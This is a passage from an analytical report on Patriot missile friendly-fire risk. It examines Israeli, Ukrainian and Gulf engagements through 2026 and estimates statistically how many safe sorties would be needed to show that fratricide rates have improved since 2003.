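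The record is not enough to separate these causes. The 31-month training figure comes from a 2006 American study, and the training may have changed before most of the engagements. If it did not, the wartime false identifications would show that even long training does not prevent every error. The Saudi comparison doesn't help much either, because Saudi Arabia's Patriots belong to a separate air defense force and it too has no confirmed Patriot shootdown of a crewed friendly aircraft. A country can therefore have a clean public record without the Israeli arrangement.

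Israel's Patriots stood near busy military airspace for more than 30 years with no reported friendly fire, though an enormous number of friendly flights must have passed within their range. Lappin and Binnie write in *Israel retires last Patriots* that the last battalion kept them at constant readiness before the war, but in quiet periods its orders probably prevented most launches, whatever the screen displayed. The record is therefore good evidence that tight control protects aircraft in peacetime and in small border clashes. It is much weaker evidence of how Israeli crews would have done in a crowded sky during a heavy attack, with permission to shoot at every missile symbol.

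### The retirement of Israel's Patriots

Israel announced in 2024 that it would close its Patriot force. The battalion commander said the system was old and hard to maintain. Globes put the price of a PAC-3 at about $6 million and a David's Sling interceptor at about $700,000. According to Lappin and Binnie, the military also wanted to replace its last foreign air defense system with an Israeli one that engineers could change quickly as enemies adapted. The last battalion switched to Iron Dome, Israel's short-range system, and took over the defense of the southern port of Eilat.

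Age and cost were reason enough for the retirement. False identifications may have added to the case, but the officials who explained the decision did not cite them. In January 2025 the US military moved about 90 Patriot interceptors from storage in Israel to Poland for delivery to Ukraine, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

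## Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Ukrainian crews have used Patriot against missiles, drones and crewed aircraft, in a combined air and missile war larger than any earlier Patriot crews had faced. On 26 August 2024 Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksiy Mes, during a Russian missile and drone attack. According to several reports, a Patriot may have shot it down. Ukraine has not published a finding on the cause. If the reports are right, the crew, much like the crews of 2003, probably had no reliable way to know where the friendly jet was.

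### Training at Fort Sill

The United States promised Ukraine a Patriot battery in late 2022. Lopez, in *Ukrainian Troops Headed to U.S. for Patriot Missile Training*, reported a plan to train 90 to 100 soldiers over several months to operate and maintain it. A smaller group of 65 began training at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in January 2023 and was due to continue in Germany, according to Defense News' *Ukrainian soldiers near finish of Patriot missile training in Oklahoma* (2023). By late March the soldiers had spent 10 weeks on the course, which Bertrand and Graef call expedited in *Ukrainian troops impress US trainers as they rapidly get up to speed*. The first Patriots reached Ukraine in April.

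American soldiers normally train for far longer. The Army's operator course plus one battalion's program up to Table VIII came to about 46 weeks, which fits the "up to a year" given in The Lowdown Blog's *Ukrainian soldiers in US master Patriot* (2023).

The trainers saved time mainly because the Ukrainians were combat veterans, aged 19 to 67, who had already used other air defense systems against Russia. A Fort Sill official said this experience allowed some parts of the course to be taught faster. The Army has not published what it cut, but it most likely cut general lessons on how air defense works. The trainees learned the basics quickly enough to get extra, intensive training that Americans on the same course rarely receive, according to Militarnyi's *The Ukrainian military is completing its training on the Patriot SAM systems*. They eventually designed their own practice scenarios based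 on tactics they had seen the Russians use. They were also good mechanics. In an article from NTSA, a US association for military training, one trainer recalls expecting a coolant leak to put a vehicle out of action for three weeks, but the Ukrainians fixed it in 20 minutes.

These soldiers had the experience that reviews of the 2003 shootdowns found American crews lacked. But ten weeks of training is less than a tenth of the 5,000 hours required by Norman's rule of thumb, and their years on Soviet equipment would not have taught them which objects Patriot tends to mislabel. Scenarios built around Russian tactics also prepare a crew more for Russian attacks than for a friendly jet in the wrong place. The instructors at Fort Sill may have taught them to question the computer's classification, as American operators now learn to, but no published account of the course mentions it.

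### Russian aircraft as targets

Ukrainian crews have deliberately used Patriot against aircraft, a role it was not assigned in Iraq. Ukraine's air force credited Patriot with shooting down Russian jets and helicopters over Russia's Bryansk region in May 2023. In 2024, a US Army air defense officer described a Patriot ambush that had destroyed an A-50, a Russian radar plane, that January. The identification of Patriot as the weapon in both cases rests on Ukrainian and American statements, but they leave little doubt that Ukraine was using it to hunt aircraft at long range.

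This makes identification more important. Ukraine's rules of engagement are secret and may, like the American ones, require higher approval to fire at aircraft. But where commanders want to shoot down aircraft, classifying a target as an aircraft is no longer much reason to hold fire, and the decision depends on whose aircraft it is.

On 24 January 2024, a Russian Il-76, a large military transport, crashed in Russia's Belgorod region, near Ukraine. Russia says that a Patriot shot it down and that it was carrying 65 Ukrainian prisoners. The Russian Investigative Committee says that the two countries had arranged a prisoner exchange for that day at a nearby border crossing, and that its examinations established that Ukraine's armed forces were involved.

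Ukraine agreed that an exchange had been due that day. It has not publicly accepted responsibility for the shootdown or confirmed which weapon was used, and its officials questioned Russia's evidence about the passengers. They also said Russia had asked them to keep the airspace safe before earlier exchanges but not before this one. The Russian committee represents one side in the war and treats the crash as a terrorist act, so its findings are not independent evidence.

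If Russia's account of the passengers and the weapon is correct, this was a different problem from the one in 2003. The Il-76 was a Russian military aircraft, and perfect classification and IFF would have confirmed that, but radar cannot show who is aboard. A crew could have known to spare this transport only if Russia had given a warning and it had reached the people approving the shot.

### Fighters and batteries after the same missiles

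Ukraine's air force was far smaller than the coalition's in 2003, so Patriot crews probably saw fewer friendly aircraft than the crews in Iraq did. But those aircraft were often in danger because they were pursuing the same targets as Patriots and other batteries. Breaking Defense's *Ukraine's lost F-16* (2024) reports that Ukrainian MiG-29s and Sukhois had intercepted cruise missiles since early in the war, and that F-16s joined them within weeks of arriving in the summer of 2024.

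Ukrainian pilots told Breaking Defense in 2022 that they had to hit a cruise missile before it passed them, because they often could not catch it from behind. A jet on this mission therefore flies toward the missile, and the gap between them closes quickly. Suppose that the missile flies at 800 km/h and the jet at 900 km/h, and that a Patriot interceptor averages 1 km per second over a distance of 30 km. All of these figures are assumed:

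- Time for the interceptor to arrive: 30 ÷ 1 = 30 seconds
- Distance the jet and the missile close in that time: (800 + 900) ÷ 3,600 × 30 ≈ 14 km

A jet 14 km from the missile when the crew fired could be right beside it when the interceptor arrived. A pilot would normally shoot and turn away before then, but the ground crew would have to know that the pilot planned to do so.

American doctrine reserves such shared zones for forces with a reliable air picture, which Ukraine does not seem to have had in 2024. Multiple sources told Breaking Defense that neither the fighters nor the batteries were using IFF in these engagements. Early in the war both sides flew some of the same types of aircraft, which raised fears of confusing them, and the practice of not using IFF carried over to the F-16s. Ukraine's defense ministry and air force did not respond to questions about it.

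If Ukrainian jets do not answer IFF interrogations, a Patriot crew cannot treat a missing reply as evidence that an aircraft is Russian. The crew has to rely on flight plans, radio calls and where the track came from, which are hard to check while missiles are arriving. Recognizing an aircraft's type from its radar echo would help with the F-16, which Russia does not fly, but much less with the MiG-29 or Sukhoi jets, which both sides fly. It is not publicly known whether Ukraine's Patriots can recognize aircraft types this way.

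### The loss of the F-16

On 26 August 2024, Mes shot down three cruise missiles and an attack drone and was going after another target when ground control lost contact, according to Kyiv Post. His aircraft crashed and he died. Ukraine's General Staff confirmed the loss three days later without giving a cause.

Novikov and Arhirova (2024) report in *Ukrainian president fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash* that Mariana Bezuhla, deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, cited unnamed sources who said a Patriot had shot the jet down. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defaming the service, but the air force did not directly deny the claim. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk on 30 August. The dismissal looked to many like an admission, though Defense Minister Rustem Umerov denied that it was connected with the crash, as Euromaidan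 Press' *NYT* (2024) reported. An air force representative said friendly fire, a technical fault and pilot error were all under consideration.

Officials who spoke anonymously contradicted one another:

- A Western official briefed on the preliminary investigation told the New York Times of indications that a Patriot had hit the jet, according to Charter 97's *NYT*.
- A day later the same newspaper quoted two senior US military officials who thought friendly fire unlikely, while The Telegraph reported that the early investigation pointed to Patriot. Kyiv Independent's *F-16 fighter jet unlikely shot down by friendly fire* carries both reports.
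- A US defense official told Reuters that the crash did not appear to be the result of Russian fire, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine loses first F-16 fighter jet in combat* (2024).

The two US officers presumably knew Patriot well, but it is unclear how much they had seen. The Ukrainian air force said at the end of August that American experts had joined the investigation, but in September General James Hecker, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, said only that the United States had offered to help and would see whether Ukraine accepted. The Western official had been briefed on the inquiry, but only on its first results.

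The other explanations also have gaps. An American official suggested pilot error to the Wall Street Journal, and Mes was new to the F-16, which handles very differently from a MiG-29. But an unnamed source told CNN that Ukraine's armed forces did not believe pilot error was the cause. Nobody has published specific evidence of a mechanical failure. Pro-Kremlin sources claimed that Russia had destroyed the jet on the ground. Neither Ukrainian nor American officials confirmed this, and it conflicts with the General Staff's account of a crash in flight.

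Breaking Defense found growing support in the Ukrainian defense community for the explanation that the F-16 flew through debris from a Russian missile that had just blown up. An anonymous industry executive said Ukraine had already lost two MiG-29s and two Sukhois that way, and several earlier losses with vague official descriptions would fit the same explanation. Ukraine has not confirmed the four cases, but debris is a real danger to any pilot who has to fly toward missiles that others are shooting at.

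The debris explanation does not necessarily clear Patriot, because a Patriot could have destroyed the missile that produced the fragments. There are at least three ways in which a battery might have brought down the jet, and they have different remedies:

| What might have happened | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The crew mistook the F-16 for a Russian aircraft or missile | An IFF reply, or the jet's own position sent over a data link |
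| The crew fired at a real missile and the interceptor homed on the F-16 near it | Keeping jets away from targets that a battery is engaging |
| The interceptor hit the missile and the F-16 flew into the fragments | The same separation, with time for the debris to fall |

The second case resembles Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, but no public evidence shows that it happened to Mes.

The safe return routes that the 2003 reviews called for would do little in any of these cases, because they protect aircraft flying home and Mes was chasing a target whose route the Russians had chosen. A more useful rule would assign each incoming missile to either the fighters or the batteries and keep the other out of the way until the engagement was over. That would require someone who could see both and contact both in time. It would also sometimes mean letting a missile through because the fighter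 assigned to it missed. Those missiles could hit Ukrainian cities, so commanders might understandably have accepted the risk to pilots.

Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation has ordered 11 forensic examinations, including one of the flight recorder data, according to Ukrinform's *SBI investigating circumstances of F-16 crash*. The bureau said it would not draw conclusions about the cause or whether any official was to blame until the examinations were complete. The Pentagon has left the subject to Ukraine. 112.ua's *F-16 Crash in Ukraine*, published some time after February 2025, describes the examinations as still under way. It treats the Patriot shootdown as established but cites no official finding.

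The flight recorder could rule out some explanations, such as an engine that failed well before the crash. Records from the Patriot batteries would be better evidence of whether one fired at the jet. In 2003 the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working data recorders, and Ukraine has not said whether its batteries recorded this attack.

### Link 16 and the flying since 2024

A Wall Street Journal opinion column in February 2025 said that a Patriot shootdown happened because the Patriots sent to Ukraine were not connected to the Link 16 radio network (Oliynyk, 2025). Dariia Kaleniuk, a co-founder of the International Centre for Ukrainian Victory, told the newspaper that nobody had expected Ukraine to get F-16s when the Patriots arrived, and that nobody fixed the problem after Western governments approved the jets a few months later. The columnist suspected that Washington had been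 too cautious to share the technology. The Pentagon would not discuss how it configures weapons for its partners.

Kaleniuk's account is plausible and fits what Breaking Defense heard about IFF. Without IFF or Link 16, a crew would have had little except voice reports to match an F-16 to a radar track. But Kaleniuk wrote the column to argue for sharing more technology with Ukraine, and it does not establish that a Patriot fired at the jet. Link 16 would have helped only if the F-16s were connected to it and the crews trusted what they saw.

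In 2003, even the isolated Patriot batteries belonged to a force with a common network. In Ukraine, donors supplied the batteries and the jets at different times, and apparently nobody was responsible for making sure they could work together before Ukraine used them together in combat.

Ukraine took a step toward fixing this in May 2025, when Kateryna Chernohorenko, a deputy defense minister, signed a license for NATO software that handles Link 16 data. Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Patriots, F-16s, Mirages to connect to NATO's "military Wi-Fi"* says the software will connect Patriots with F-16s and French-made Mirage 2000s. Overt Defense's *Ukraine Signs on for Link 16* (2025) adds that NATO's early warning aircraft could then direct Ukrainian fighters toward cruise missiles, and that in theory NATO jets could fly over Ukraine with less fear of friendly fire. The license only permits Ukraine to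 use the software, and Ukraine has not announced which batteries are connected. Its Soviet-built fighters and air defenses would still need another way to share data.

The number of friendly flights has meanwhile grown. According to Militarnyi's *Over 600 Missiles and 2,500 UAVs* (2026), Ukraine's F-16s had shot down more than 3,150 targets by September 2026, or about four a day since their first interceptions. Peck (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s F-16s are being worn out from intercepting Russian drones* that hunting drones is wearing out the small fleet.

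Officials have not blamed Ukrainian air defenses for any of three aircraft lost in the summer of 2026. In June a Su-24M bomber crashed, killing both crew members, and investigators were examining a possible bird strike, according to Censor.NET's *SBI examines bird strike theory in fatal Su-24M crash*. In July an F-16 pilot ejected while intercepting air targets. The air force's preliminary explanation, quoted in Центр журналистских расследований's *Во время боевого задания упал истребитель F-16, пилот катапультировался* (2026), was "an emergency on board". In August a MiG-29 caught fire when its own missile malfunctioned during launch, according to Greet's *Ukrainian MiG-29 Crashes After Air to Air Missile Misfire* (2026). The explanations for the first two losses are provisional, and "an emergency on board" could have many causes.

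This is some evidence that friendly fire has been uncommon, but its strength depends on where the F-16s were flying. If Patriots had shot down one F-16 for every 100 interceptions the jets made within Patriot range, and all 3,150 interceptions had been within range, Ukraine would have lost about 31 jets, too many to hide. If only a tenth of the interceptions had been within range, the expected loss would be about three, which a government at war might be able to conceal. Many of the drones probably came down far from any Patriot, since Ukraine has few batteries and uses them to protect its most important sites. The absence of later reports therefore rules out a very high rate of friendly fire, but it does not show that the new data links have solved the problem.

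## US and allied batteries in the Gulf, 2022 to 2026

American crews fired Patriots in the United Arab Emirates in January 2022, in Qatar in June 2025, and around the Gulf in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. These engagements are the most direct test of the changes made after 2003 because the crews, unlike foreign ones, worked under the US Army's revised training and rules. No public report of these engagements establishes that an American Patriot hit a friendly aircraft. That is encouraging, but crews had few chances to make that mistake in 2022 and 2025, and nobody has published the figures needed to judge the 2026 war.

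The crews probably had better software than their predecessors in Iraq. The PDB-8 software release, which the Army planned to keep installing through 2021, corrected some classification errors and removed some false tracks. The Army has not said which release each battery in the Gulf was using.

### Al Dhafra and Al Udeid

On 24 January 2022 the Houthis fired two ballistic missiles at Al Dhafra, an air base south of Abu Dhabi that housed about 2,000 US troops. US Central Command said that its crews fired several Patriot interceptors while Emirati forces also engaged the missiles, and that neither missile hit the base. US crews fired Patriots again during a Houthi attack a week later, but the Pentagon credited Emirati interceptors with stopping it.

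The Emirates have some of the busiest civilian airspace in the region, and Al Dhafra also hosts military aircraft, so the US batteries had a lot of friendly traffic to avoid. But they had only a few missiles to engage, and each attack was over within minutes. US batteries had been in the Gulf for years before these attacks without shooting down a friendly aircraft, but as with Israel's Patriots, such quiet periods are weak evidence of safety.

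On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, a large air base in Qatar, in retaliation for American strikes on its nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterward that 44 American soldiers with two Patriot batteries had stayed to defend the base, and that Qatari Patriot crews had fought alongside them. He believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in US military history, and said the American soldiers had about two minutes to succeed or fail. The oldest of them was a 28-year-old captain, and the youngest was a 21-year-old private with less than two years of service.

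President Trump said that Iran had fired 14 missiles and that the defenders had stopped 13. He said they had let the other one go because it was no threat. The Pentagon later acknowledged that a missile had hit a communications dome at the base.

There were almost no friendly aircraft near the base because Iran had given warning of the attack, the United States had already moved most of its aircraft away, and Qatar had closed its airspace. In Iraq, friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, whereas at Al Udeid nearly everything approaching the base was a missile. Even automatic mode would have carried little risk of fratricide that evening, though the military has not said which mode the crews used. The engagement is good evidence that young American crews could handle a fast missile attack, but it provides very little evidence about whether they would have spared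 a returning jet that appeared on the scope as a missile.

### The war with Iran

The war of 2026 was a harder test than Iraq because the threats were mixed, and Patriot crews could no longer assume that nearly every aircraft overhead was friendly. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the fighting on 1 March included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) reports that a Qatari F-15 shot down two Iranian Su-24 bombers heading for Al Udeid that week. The Defense Science Board had expected Patriot to fight this kind of combined war one day.

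Friendly air traffic was also heavy. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury Lead Inspector General Report to the United States Congress* (2026) counts more than 50,000 US service members in the region. US Transportation Command flew more than 1,500 air missions in support of the war, including 30 to 40 a day directly into the region at the peak. Central Command also spread out its forces, often to bases it had not used before, to make them harder for missiles to hit. This probably made friendly flights less predictable for the batteries, which rely partly on familiar routes and bases to recognize friendly aircraft.

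During the war, an attack on Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia damaged an E-3 early warning aircraft, according to news reports collected in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). E-3s help identify aircraft, and in 2003 one correctly identified the two F/A-18s when Patriot did not. The United States has few E-3s, and with one fewer in the air, a battery may have to rely more on its own radar.

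The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that American crews used Patriot against ballistic missiles alongside the higher-altitude THAAD system and Navy destroyers. A CSIS estimate reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation puts US use at 1,060 to 1,430 of a stock of 2,330 Patriot missiles. Despite its headline, the Washington Examiner's *US has used more than half of Patriot interceptors in Iran war* describes another CSIS estimate of about a third. Under either estimate, US crews fired far more missiles than in Iraq and carried out hundreds of engagements, compared with 11 in 2003.

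Officials have released little about how the crews made their decisions. POGO's *Exquisite Defense Fails in Practice*, a critical commentary from a Washington watchdog group, describes government statements on the war as limited and finds gaps in public knowledge of how US forces performed. The military has not said whether batteries still needed higher approval only for shots at aircraft, how often crews used automatic mode, or whether they used the Weapon Safe consent control. Without this information, an absence of friendly-fire shootdowns would not show which of the changes had helped prevent them.

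The most complete public record of American losses, a Congressional Research Service list updated on 5 October, includes no aircraft known to have been shot down by a Patriot. It covers 81 US aircraft lost or damaged since the war began and attributes only three of those cases to friendly fire, all F-15Es over Kuwait. The list draws on news reports and official statements, and it gives no cause for some of the losses. For example, it includes at least 45 MQ-9 Reaper drones lost in operations against Iran, without a breakdown of how. A Patriot could have destroyed one of them by mistake, as may have happened to a Saudi drone in 2019, and the public might never hear of it, though a pilot's death would be much harder to conceal. The list also leaves out allied and civilian aircraft.

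### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

The F-15Es crashed at 11:03 p.m. Washington time on 1 March, the morning of 2 March in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM announced that Kuwaiti air defenses had mistakenly shot the jets down, but it did not name the weapon. It said that Kuwait had acknowledged the shootdown and that the cause was under investigation.

People usually take "air defenses" to mean ground-based missiles, and Kuwait has Patriots, so an early rumor was that a Patriot was responsible for the losses. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* compared them with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The comparison was easy to make because the battery that hit the Tornado had also been in Kuwait.

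Two days after Central Command's statement, the Wall Street Journal published a different account, citing three people familiar with initial reports of the incident. They said a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and brought down all three jets, according to TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026). Several Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and one hit a base and killed six Americans. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that Air & Space Forces Magazine published a similar account from its own sources.

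Videos posted online support the fighter explanation. One appears to show a missile hitting an F-15E with an F/A-18 close by. TWZ thought the footage was probably genuine, though unconfirmed, and that the weapon was probably a Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile. Another shows an F-15E spinning toward the ground with its rear section on fire as the two crew members eject. That damage fits a small warhead exploding near the engines. A PAC-2 carries a much larger warhead and a PAC-3 hits the target directly, so either would probably have broken up more of the aircraft.

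How a pilot could make this mistake three times at close range is much harder to explain. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that a ground controller might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, so that the pilot saw what he expected to see, but considered even this "bordering on implausible." An accidental launch might account for one loss but not for three. On 17 June, Iranian state television broadcast an interview with three men who said they had bombed Camp Buehring, a US Army base in Kuwait, from two F-5 fighters flying below 50 feet, and that the raid had confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the American jets (Binnie, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*). The men had an interest in taking credit and could hardly have known what the Kuwaiti pilot was thinking, though Central Command had already confirmed that Iranian aircraft were attacking on the day of the shootdowns.

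Officials have not publicly settled the question. Binnie described the Wall Street Journal's account as uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's October list records only friendly fire over Kuwait, and in December the Associated Press was still attributing the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses." The most likely explanation is that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three jets. If a Patriot was responsible, Central Command's statement suggests that a Kuwaiti crew fired it, and the US Army's changes did not apply to Kuwaiti crews.

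The incident bears on one of the older recommendations. Defense Daily's *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* blames coalition forces for fighting one battle from "multiple, unconnected air pictures," a complaint the reviews after 2003 had also made about Patriot and the forces around it. The commentary does not establish what the Kuwaiti pilot or controllers could see. A shared picture would still have been useful whichever weapon fired, because a controller who knew where the F-15Es were could have called off the attack.

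### Losses to American ships and aircraft

On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, and its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command released a preliminary assessment that blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*), so this was not a Patriot shootdown. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reports that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet directly. An American official confirmed that US forces had fired on it (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). The Pentagon announced the same day that it would use the term "Incorrect Targeting" instead of "friendly fire".

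In December 2024, the crew of the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a returning US F/A-18 for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. The error closely resembles the 2003 Patriot errors, although the cruiser had a combat information center like the one that inspired the Army's Fire Coordination Center. Having a larger team with more information evidently did not remove the risk of such mistakes.

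| Date | Aircraft lost | Who fired | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | One US F/A-18 | US Navy cruiser | Ship's missile |
| 1 March 2026 | Three US F-15Es | Kuwaiti forces | Probably missiles from an F/A-18 |
| 4 December 2026 | One US F-16 | Another US aircraft | Not announced |

These five losses should not count against Patriot, but they show that friendly fire remained common enough for crews to take seriously. They also show that a force can reduce one weapon's errors while its pilots remain in danger from other friendly weapons.

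### The explosion in Bahrain

In the best-documented Patriot accident of the war, an explosion over the Mahazza neighborhood on Sitra island, Bahrain, injured 32 people and damaged about 60 homes early on 9 March. Central Command blamed an Iranian drone and called reports of a failed Patriot a lie. On 21 March Bahrain acknowledged that a Patriot had been involved and said the Patriot had intercepted a drone, according to *Bahrain says Patriot missile system involved in March 9 blast* (Landay, Pell and El Dahan, 2026).

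In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with moderate-to-high confidence that the missile came from an American battery near Riffa, about 7 km from the damaged homes. The battery had occupied its site since at least 2009, while Bahrain did not receive its own Patriots until 2024. The site had unpaved roads and no permanent buildings, like American Patriot sites elsewhere and unlike the Bahraini ones.

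A video filmed close to the battery was the main evidence for what happened. It shows a steep smoke trail from an earlier interceptor, then a second one flying low toward the horizon. The researchers worked out where the camera was and used the height of a building in the frame to estimate that the interceptor was about 240 meters above sea level when it passed out of sight. Depending on which launcher had fired it, it was then 1,000 to 1,700 meters short of the damaged area. A flash followed 1.3 seconds later. At the estimated speed of 1.1 to 1.3 km per second, the interceptor would have covered:

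- 1.3 × 1.1 ≈ 1.4 km at the lower speed
- 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 1.7 km at the higher speed

That puts it roughly over the neighborhood when the flash occurred. The damage extended over several streets and there was no crater, which fits an explosion in the air better than a drone hitting the ground. Fragments also pierced the wall of a house 120 meters farther along the missile's path. The PAC-2's 84 kg fragmentation warhead could have done this, whereas the PAC-3's warhead weighs only about 330 grams.

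Lewis was not a neutral judge, since he had called Patriot "a lemon" in 2018, but others checked the finding about the battery. *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* (Landay, Pell and Hartman, 2026) reports that Reuters confirmed the locations of the video and the damage, and that three outside experts found no reason to dispute the conclusion. An audio specialist also found that the explosion must have been more than four miles from the camera, because the clip ends 19 seconds after the flash and the blast is never heard.

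Why the interceptor exploded there is less certain. The researchers considered four explanations, each of which points to a different problem:

| What might have happened | Researchers' judgment | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The battery fired two interceptors at a real target and one malfunctioned | Most plausible | Equipment failure |
| The interceptor hit a low-flying drone over the homes, as Bahrain says | Less convincing without drone debris | The decision to fire low over a residential area |
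| The battery fired at a false radar return | Possible | A false track, as in 2003 |
| The interceptor missed and a drone exploded by itself | Unlikely | Failure to stop the drone |

Bahrain denies a malfunction, but Patriots do occasionally misfire, and one hit a farm in Qatar in 2007. If the missile malfunctioned, neither a consent control nor better classification could have prevented the explosion, because the crew would have been right to fire. A false radar return would be far more relevant to the changes made after 2003, since PDB-8 was supposed to remove some false tracks from the scope. But no published evidence favors that explanation over the others, so the explosion should not count as a repeat of the errors made in Iraq.

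If the crew did intercept a drone, the researchers thought the decision was irresponsible and out of character for the US military. Firing a PAC-2 at a drone can endanger the people below as much as the drone does. The crew may have been protecting the oil refinery on Sitra, which was under attack that night, and may have had little time to consider where the interceptor would explode.

The official accounts of the explosion are also a reason to give less weight to the absence of reported shootdowns. Bahrain took 12 days to mention the Patriot, and did so in answer to reporters' questions. Human Rights Watch documented arrests in Bahrain of people who had posted videos of attacks, and several people Reuters contacted were afraid to speak. Airwars, which records civilian harm in wars, relied partly on a Facebook video in which a resident told a reporter about his neighbor's injuries. Since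 an explosion over a residential neighborhood was this hard to find out about, the loss of a drone over the desert could easily have gone unreported.

### How many safe flights would show improvement

A simple calculation shows how large a clean record has to be before luck becomes a poor explanation for it. It is an illustration and not a measurement of Patriot's present safety. Suppose that nothing had improved since 2003 and that Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft in every 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500. If each loss is independent of the others, the chance of getting through a given number of sorties without any loss is:

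- e^(−sorties ÷ 20,500)

| Friendly sorties | Losses expected at the 2003 rate | Chance of no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.24 | 78 percent |
| 20,500 | 1 | 37 percent |
| 41,000 | 2 | 14 percent |
| 61,500 | 3 | 5 percent |

It would take about 61,500 comparable sorties without a friendly-fire loss to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the loss rate had fallen below that of 2003. Even a campaign as large as the invasion of Iraq would not be enough, because a Patriot force that had not improved would have about a one-in-seven chance of completing it without such a loss.

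The real requirement is probably higher. The calculation treats the 2003 rate as exact, but it comes from only two shootdowns, and the crews of 2003 may have been unlucky. A test that allows for this starts from the two losses that did happen and asks how likely it is that both would fall in the earlier campaign if the danger had never changed. If the later campaign had n sorties, that chance is:

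- (41,000 ÷ (41,000 + n))²

If the shootdown rate has not changed since 2003, the probability of no Patriot shootdowns in the later campaign drops to 5 percent at about 142,000 sorties. A single shootdown in that campaign would raise the number of sorties needed to show a lower rate. Even if the 2003 rate is treated as exact, that number would be about 97,000 with one loss.

The engagements at Al Dhafra and Al Udeid fell far short of both figures, because those at Al Dhafra were too brief and the friendly aircraft had already left Al Udeid.

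The war with Iran might have involved 61,500 comparable flights. That would have taken an average of 220 a day over the 280 days from 28 February to 4 December 2026, which is plausible given that so many American forces were in the Gulf and that coalition aircraft flew about 1,370 sorties a day over Iraq in 2003. But most of those days came after the April ceasefire, when combat had slowed and crews had less reason to fire at a doubtful symbol on their screens. If only the days of heavy missile attack count, and there were an assumed 40 of them, reaching 61,500 would have taken more than 1,500 flights a day, which is more than in Iraq.

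To count, the flights also had to pass within view of an American Patriot battery that was free to fire. An F-15E flying to Iran from Jordan might never have come near one in the Gulf. The 2003 total has the same weakness, since many of the 41,000 sorties must have stayed out of Patriot's range. If only half of them came within range, the danger to each of those flights was twice as high as the calculation assumes, and about 30,750 exposed flights without a loss would now meet the standard. There is no public count of exposed flights for either campaign, so it is impossible to say whether the 2026 war met the standard. No other campaign since 2003 is known to have met it either.

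The share of engagements that went wrong, 18 percent in 2003, cannot replace a count of flights, because it falls whenever the enemy fires more missiles. If US crews in 2026 fired two interceptors at each target, as Lewis and colleagues think was common, the CSIS estimates imply roughly 390 to 715 engagements. If 61,500 friendly sorties had passed the batteries and the error rate per sortie had not changed since 2003, the crews would have shot down about three friendly aircraft, which is less than 1 percent of their engagements.

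The Army could answer the question with far fewer flights by using the batteries' records to count wrong labels, which were common in 2003, instead of shootdowns, which are rare. If the computer had been mislabeling one friendly sortie in 1,000, the rate assumed in an earlier example, about 3,000 sorties without a wrong label would show improvement with the same 95 percent confidence. The count would require comparing Patriot recordings with the flight records of friendly aircraft, and the Army has not released any such comparison from the Gulf.
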